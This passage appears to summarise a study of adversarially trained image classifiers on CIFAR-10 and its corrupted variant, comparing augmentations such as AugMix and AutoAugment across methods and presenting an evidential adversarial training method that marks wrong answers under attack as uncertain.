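Accuracy under attack varies by less than two points across augmentations within each method, but by up to six points across methods. AugMix helps surprisingly little on corrupted images here, adding less than a point for plain adversarial training and TRADES-EMFF and slightly lowering accuracy for IKL-AT. With ordinary training, AugMix reaches about 87% on CIFAR-10-C, roughly ten points more than with any of these three methods, so adversarial training has little benefit for someone who expects corruptions such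 as bad weather but no attacks.

AugMix also made TRADES unstable. Accuracy under attack averaged 47.7% over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 52.9% and 0.4 points for basic augmentation. AutoAugment helped most on corrupted images, raising accuracy by 5.4 points with TRADES-EMFF and 3.7 with TRADES, but it slightly lowered accuracy with plain adversarial training. Its operations may include brightness and contrast changes that overlap with the test corruptions.

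Sournac and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a network is uncertain when an attack succeeds, so that a user can reject the answer. Higher accuracy under attack did not guarantee this. Averaged over the four augmentations, IKL-AT had a higher mean accuracy on clean and attacked images than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but it was slightly worse at ranking its wrong answers as uncertain. In the AugMix runs, the best of three earlier methods could answer only 26% of attacked images if the user allowed at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong.

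Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), has the network output an amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class. The probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k\alpha_k},\qquad \alpha_c=e_c+1.$$

With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for "frog" and none for the others give a probability of 91/100. Nine units give 10/19, or 53%, so weak evidence produces low confidence. During training, an attack changes the logarithms of the $\alpha_c$ as much as it can, and the loss penalises the change.

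EV-AT raised the mean accuracy on clean and attacked images to 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method, and ranked wrong answers as uncertain more reliably. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 79.9% with basic augmentation and 81.1% with AutoAugment, though TRADES-EMFF did slightly better with AutoAugment. Part of the gain comes from an existing technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Without it, EV-AT's mean accuracy with AugMix fell from 71.5% to 68.5%.
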